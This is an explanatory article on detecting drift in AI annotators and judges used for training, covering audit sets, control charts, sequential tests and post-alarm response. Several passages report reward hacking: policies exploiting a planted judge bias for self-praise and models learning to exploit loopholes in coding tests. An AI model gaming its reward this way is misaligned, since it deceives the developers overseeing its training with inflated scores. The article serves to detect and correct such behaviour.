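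A fixed audit set contains the same responses every time, so it tests the annotator without being affected by what the policy learns. But the policy could exploit a loophole in every new response without changing the annotator's score on the fixed set, so detecting this requires a fresh sample of the policy's responses.

Any of the three changes can affect disagreement on the fresh sample, so developers need the other two checks to find the cause. Suppose disagreement on fresh samples rises from 15% to 22%. If disagreement on the fixed set has risen too, the annotator has probably changed. If it hasn't, people can relabel some of the old items without seeing the stored labels. If they still choose as they did before, the likely cause is the policy's new responses.

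People also change their judgments when nothing else has changed. Thomas and colleagues cite a study in which assessors who saw a document a second time repeated their first label only 52% of the time. The developer therefore has to know how often raters normally disagree with the stored labels, and look for a change in that rate or in the direction of the disagreements. A change of raters can also be mistaken for a change in standards.

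### Keeping a fixed audit set

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) sets out a protocol for fixed audit sets. The protocol is for business researchers who use language models to label documents, but most of it applies to training labels too. Each set consists of items with agreed human labels or "canary" items, on which a superficial cue points to the wrong answer.

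The researcher records the provider, model, version, date, numerical precision, batch size and hardware, and reruns the set whenever the provider, version, precision or decoding settings change. In long projects, the researcher also runs a routine check, for example every quarter. If reliability "degrades materially", the researcher pauses the work or returns to the old version.

Under the protocol, researchers should fix their thresholds in advance, but it doesn't define "materially" numerically. Its only numerical limit on agreement is a kappa of 0.4 between different prompts or models, below which it requires human review or a new design. With two equally common labels, a kappa of 0.4 means 70% agreement. An annotator's agreement could fall from 85% to 75% without reaching such a limit, so a developer needs a stricter one for drift. Quarterly checks are also too infrequent for a training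 run that lasts a few weeks.

Comparing an annotator's old and new versions item by item gives a better threshold. Suppose the old version gets 150 of 1,000 fixed items wrong. The new version corrects 20 of these errors and makes 40 new ones, so it gets 170 wrong. If the versions were equally good, the 60 changed items should split about evenly between corrections and new errors, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √60 ≈ 7.7. The observed difference of 20 is 2.6 standard deviations, which is fairly strong evidence of a decline. If each version were instead tested on a separate random sample of 1,000 items, the same error rates would differ by only 1.2 standard deviations.

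Rerunning the set is cheap once people have labelled it. A strong judge cost $0.00156 per call in one 2026 experiment, and at that price relabelling 1,000 items costs $1.56. A developer can therefore rerun the set every day to catch updates that the provider doesn't announce, as well as after each known change.

The set becomes less useful over time, however. Thomas and colleagues had to build harder sets because better models came close to a perfect score on the old ones. The policy's responses also become less like the stored ones during training. A developer can freeze each month's fresh sample as a new, dated set and keep the older sets, so that a new annotator version has to pass tests on both recent and old responses. None of the items in these sets should enter the training data.

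### How long does a control chart take to raise the alarm?

Fresh samples need human labels every time, so they are usually small, and chance moves their results. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, separates such movements from real changes. Suppose people check 400 current labels a week and normally disagree with the annotator on 15% of them. The standard deviation of the weekly rate is

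√(0.15 · 0.85 / 400) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

The usual limit is three standard deviations above the baseline, which is 20.4% here, or 82 disagreements in 400. If nothing changes, the rate will exceed this limit by chance in about 0.2% of weeks, or roughly once every ten years.

Because the chart is set to give so few false alarms, it is slow to detect small changes. If the true rate rises to 18%, the chart signals in only about 11% of weeks, so the developer waits nine weeks on average for an alarm. If the rate jumps to 25%, the chart has a 98% chance of signaling in the first week.

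A cumulative-sum chart (CUSUM) detects small, lasting changes faster because it adds up excesses that are too small to matter individually. At a baseline of 15%, the developer expects 60 disagreements a week, and a rise to 18% would make it 72. The chart uses the midpoint, 66, as its reference:

new total = max(0, old total + this week's disagreements − 66)

In a normal week the total tends to fall, though never below zero. If the true rate rises to 18%, the total grows by about six a week. The table shows an invented example in which that rise comes after the first week and the alarm is set at 22.

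| Week | Disagreements in 400 | Rate | Excess over 66 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 15.3% | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | 74 | 18.5% | +8 | 8 |
| 3 | 68 | 17.0% | +2 | 10 |
| 4 | 77 | 19.3% | +11 | 21 |
| 5 | 71 | 17.8% | +5 | 26 (alarm) |

No single week comes near the control chart's limit of 82, but the CUSUM total passes its limit of 22 in week 5. By a standard approximation, the CUSUM detects this rise after 4.4 weeks on average, about half as long as the control chart takes, and gives false alarms about as rarely. It uses about 1,800 human labels before detecting the rise, compared with about 3,600 for the control chart. Quadrupling the weekly sample would shorten the control chart's delay to 1.6 weeks, but it would still use about 2,500 labels.

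### What to plot

As the example of annotators A and B showed, equal disagreement rates can hide different biases. Suppose the annotator wrongly picks the longer response 30 times and the shorter one 30 times in an ordinary week, and the split later becomes 45 and 15. Neither chart triggers an alarm, but the annotator now picks the longer response 7.5 percentage points more often than people do. A chart of that difference, with its limit at about 5.8 points, would trigger one. For a verifier, the developer should likewise plot false positives and false negatives separately.

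Every additional chart adds false alarms. If twenty independent charts track different features and tasks, and each has a 0.2% chance of a false alarm per week, together they will give about two false alarms a year. Small groups also have wide limits. If only 40 of the 400 items involve code, the limit for code is 32%, so that chart will detect only a large change.

One week of 400 labels measures the baseline disagreement rate only to within 3.5 points, while eight weeks of labels measure it to within 1.2. A developer who updates the baseline every week from recent data will miss slow drift, because the limit set from the baseline rises along with the disagreement rate.

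### What goes wrong with repeated significance tests

Many teams monitor an AI judge for drift by repeating an ordinary significance test whenever new data arrive. A single test at the 5% level has a one in twenty chance of a false alarm. If they run the test every week for a year on separate samples, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 93%.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured this problem in simulated product monitoring. Each of the 60 streams contained 1,200 responses, and after every fifth response the current judge also scored an item from a fixed, human-labelled set. A common test compares recent scores with the baseline after every new score. It gave a false alarm in 75% of the streams that had no drift, and in 67% on a second dataset, which contained summaries instead of assistant answers.

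Li's alternative is a test that stays valid however often someone checks the result. It works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. In the weekly audit, the developer could start with a stake of 1 and multiply it by 1.2 for each disagreement and by 0.9647 for each agreement. If the true disagreement rate is still 15%, these factors average 1, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty, even if the audit runs for years. If the true rate is 18%, the stake typically grows almost fourfold each week and reaches 20 in two to three weeks.

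In this simple version, the stake typically shrinks while nothing changes, which can delay detection later. After ten quiet weeks, the stake would take about twelve weeks at 18% to reach 20. The CUSUM never falls below zero, so a quiet period can't delay it in this way, but it will give a false alarm if it runs long enough. Li reduces the delay by adjusting the size of each bet to the scores so far.

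Li tested the method on two real changes of judge. In the first, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, which shifted average scores by at most 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale, mostly upwards. With 200 fixed items, the method detected the change in all 60 streams of assistant answers, after a median of about 100 rescored items, and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries, after a median of about 111. With 50 fixed items and a quarter as many rescorings, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 streams of each kind.

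A Page–Hinkley detector, closely related to the CUSUM, detected the same change in 8% of the streams of answers and 40% of the streams of summaries. This result comes from one simulation with one way of setting the detector's threshold, so it is weak evidence against cumulative charts in general.

### A stricter judge looks like a worse product

In Li's second test, the same judge received a stricter scoring prompt. Most scores fell, so monitoring only the current responses would have indicated that the product had gotten worse. Li's rule therefore requires a wait after an alarm on the current responses. If the fixed set also triggers an alarm within a specified number of responses, the rule attributes the change to the judge.

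The rule wrongly attributed the change in scores to the product in 29 of 120 streams of answers with a wait of 50 responses, and in 10 with a wait of 300. For summaries, where the stricter prompt lowered scores more, the longer wait reduced the errors from 5 to 0. The fixed set also has to be large enough to raise its alarm in time. In a related test with an artificial change, a set of 50 rarely rescored items led to the same error in 48 of 60 streams.

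The same confusion can arise in training. If the annotator becomes more lenient during a run, average reward rises and the policy seems to improve faster than it does. If the annotator becomes stricter, the developer may discard a good policy. Li's experiments don't test the case where the annotator stays the same and the policy learns to exploit it. The fixed set can't detect this, so the method can supplement fresh samples of the policy's output but can't replace them.

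### Two monitoring systems in use

Microsoft's search engine Bing was combining fixed and fresh audits by 2023. According to Thomas and colleagues, language models had produced the labels for most of its internal quality measures since late 2022. Bing also used such labels as AI feedback in training. Retraining parts of its ranking system on them improved relevance in one step by about as much as six months of ordinary work.

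Every week at Bing, trained assessors relabelled a stratified sample of the model's recent labels. The team watched for shifts in how often, and in what kinds of case, the assessors disagreed with the model. Bing also had the model relabel a large, constant set of queries. The team expected these labels to stay the same from day to day, so any change pointed to a fault in the labelling system.

Large changes were rare, and when the team investigated them, the model was right as often as the assessors. An alarm therefore shows that something has changed, but not that the annotator is wrong. Thomas and colleagues don't give the size of the weekly sample or the limits that triggered an investigation, so readers can't work out how small a change the system would have caught.

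Kong and colleagues describe Netflix's system in more detail. Each week, at least three people rate each of about 300 explanations. The sample has fixed shares of explanations that passed at once, passed after revision or failed, and it favours newer titles, where drift is most likely. Netflix scores the judge and each rater against the majority label. The system raises an alert if the judge's score is below the raters' average by more than two standard deviations of the raters' scores.

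This limit allows for difficult weeks, when people disagree more. But three raters give only a very rough estimate of the standard deviation. If they score 91%, 92% and 93%, the judge needs 90%. If they score 88%, 92% and 96%, the average is the same but the judge needs only 84%. A judge that slipped from 91% to 86% would trigger an alert in the first case and pass in the second. The raters also have an advantage over the judge, because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority.

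No alert occurred during a five-week test with tens of millions of members, so Netflix has not yet tested its response to one in live use. If an alert occurs, Netflix will use the newly labelled examples to adjust the judge's instructions, have people review the new instructions before they go live, and keep the old ones in case the new ones fail.

### When reward rises and quality doesn't

During training, developers can also compare the reward with an independent score of the same responses. This idea goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its labels. When they optimised policies against a smaller model, that model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and later fell.

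For best-of-N sampling, they found that the large model's score roughly follows

d · (a − b · d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy

With a = 1 and b = 0.1, for example, the score peaks at d = 5 and returns to its initial value at d = 10. The constants depend on the reward model, so a developer can't predict the peak and has to measure quality during training.

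Wang and colleagues show such a divergence with an AI judge. Their reward was an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus for a planted bias, so they could track the two parts separately. In the six runs where the policy exploited the bias, total reward kept climbing while the ordinary judge's score levelled off or fell. In one run with medical questions, the bonus went to answers that praised themselves. The policy's score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, fell from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without the bias raised it to 47.4.

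In ordinary training, nobody can subtract the bias like this. The independent score has to come from people or from another model, and another model may share the annotator's errors. Getting precise enough scores from people is expensive. If people compare 400 responses from each saved version of the policy with responses from the original model, a fall in the win rate from 60% to 55% between two versions is only 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. A growing gap between the reward and the independent score doesn't prove drift by itself, because the two may use different scales. A clearer warning is an independent score that stops rising or falls while the reward keeps rising.

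Exploitation can spread quickly once it begins. In five of Wang's six runs, the planted habit became at least 40% more common within 100 steps of its onset. Those 100 steps may take days for a large model and less than an hour for a small one, so developers should schedule audits by training steps rather than by the calendar. Small batches are enough to detect such large changes. If the disagreement rate jumps from 15% to 50%, the rate in a batch of 40 items will exceed the three-sigma limit 99% of the time.

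### Can anything give an earlier warning?

Wang and colleagues also tested automatic monitors on training logs. Two monitors that assessed the policy's outputs without comparing different stages of training each missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. An AI agent found it in all six by comparing early responses with late ones, proposing a suspicious habit and then counting how often it appeared. The agent's estimates of when exploitation began were off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of one run. Because all six runs contained exploitation, the comparison doesn't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a healthy run.

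KL divergence is a poor way to detect drift. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a policy can adopt a habit such as a flattering tone while barely changing the divergence. The survey describes evaluator stress tests as an alternative. At intervals during training, the developer changes the formatting of some of the policy's current responses and damages the content of others. If the annotator's scores react more to formatting than to content, recent gains in reward are suspect.

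Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, look for warning signs in the policy itself. They trained models on coding tasks whose tests had loopholes, and measured how well the models could predict which solutions would pass and where passing differed from being correct. The models developed this ability before they used the loopholes regularly. A score based on direct questions to the model predicted when exploitation would start and how severe it would be, even while it was still rare. The experiments used loopholes in program tests, and such tests are much simpler than an AI annotator's preferences.

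Some definitions of failure are met too late to serve as warnings. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) counts a run as reward hacking when responses that exploit the loophole outnumber correct ones, or when the share of correct responses falls below half its initial value. These criteria are sensible for comparing countermeasures in an experiment, but a developer would want to act long before a run meets them.

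### What should happen after an alarm?

The developer first saves the current weights and pauses training, because more updates on faulty labels can make the damage worse. The developer then reruns the annotator on the fixed audit set, which takes little time and money, and uses the result to decide what to do next.

If the annotator has changed, the developer can restore the old version, provided it is still available. The labels since the last good audit are suspect, so the developer should redo them with the old version. The developer should also return the policy to a checkpoint from before the change, because restoring the annotator alone would not undo what the policy has already learned from the faulty labels.

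If the fixed set shows no change and people stand by their old labels, the developer should sort the recent disagreements by task, length, format and other features. Suppose disagreement has risen from 15% to 25% overall, but only from 15% to 16% among responses without lists. Lists are then the likely cause of the errors, which the tests described earlier can check. Besides rolling back the policy, the developer has to correct the labels, change the annotator's instructions or remove the faulty part of the reward. Otherwise the same annotator would reward the same habit again.

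If the standard has changed, the annotator may need new instructions even though its behavior hasn't changed. People then have to relabel the fixed set, and the charts need a new baseline.

Kleinkop and colleagues tested automatic rewriting of a judge's prompt on conversations from online shops. The rewriting restored accuracy after a simulated shift in the cases, but no method or schedule worked best in all settings. They gave the system a human score for every conversation, which a real developer wouldn't have. They also point out that a prompt revision can fix known errors but break cases that the judge used to handle well. Every repair should therefore pass the fixed audit set and a fresh sample before training resumes.

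False alarms can leave computers idle, require extra human labels and, if they lead to an unnecessary rollback, discard good training. Staff may also start to ignore alarms if most turn out to be false. A developer can reduce these problems by responding in two stages. If the weekly audit finds 75 or more disagreements (18.8%), people could immediately label another 400 items while the run continues. Chance alone would produce that many disagreements about once a year. The run stops only if the second sample also has at least 75.

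This rule would stop the run by chance about once in thirty years. After a true rise to 18%, it would stop the run in seven weeks on average, compared with nine for the single limit at 82. The CUSUM is still faster for a rise of this size. A two-stage rule is also unsuitable if the first sample shows something severe, such as half of the accepted answers being empty, because a short pause would then do much less harm than another day of training.
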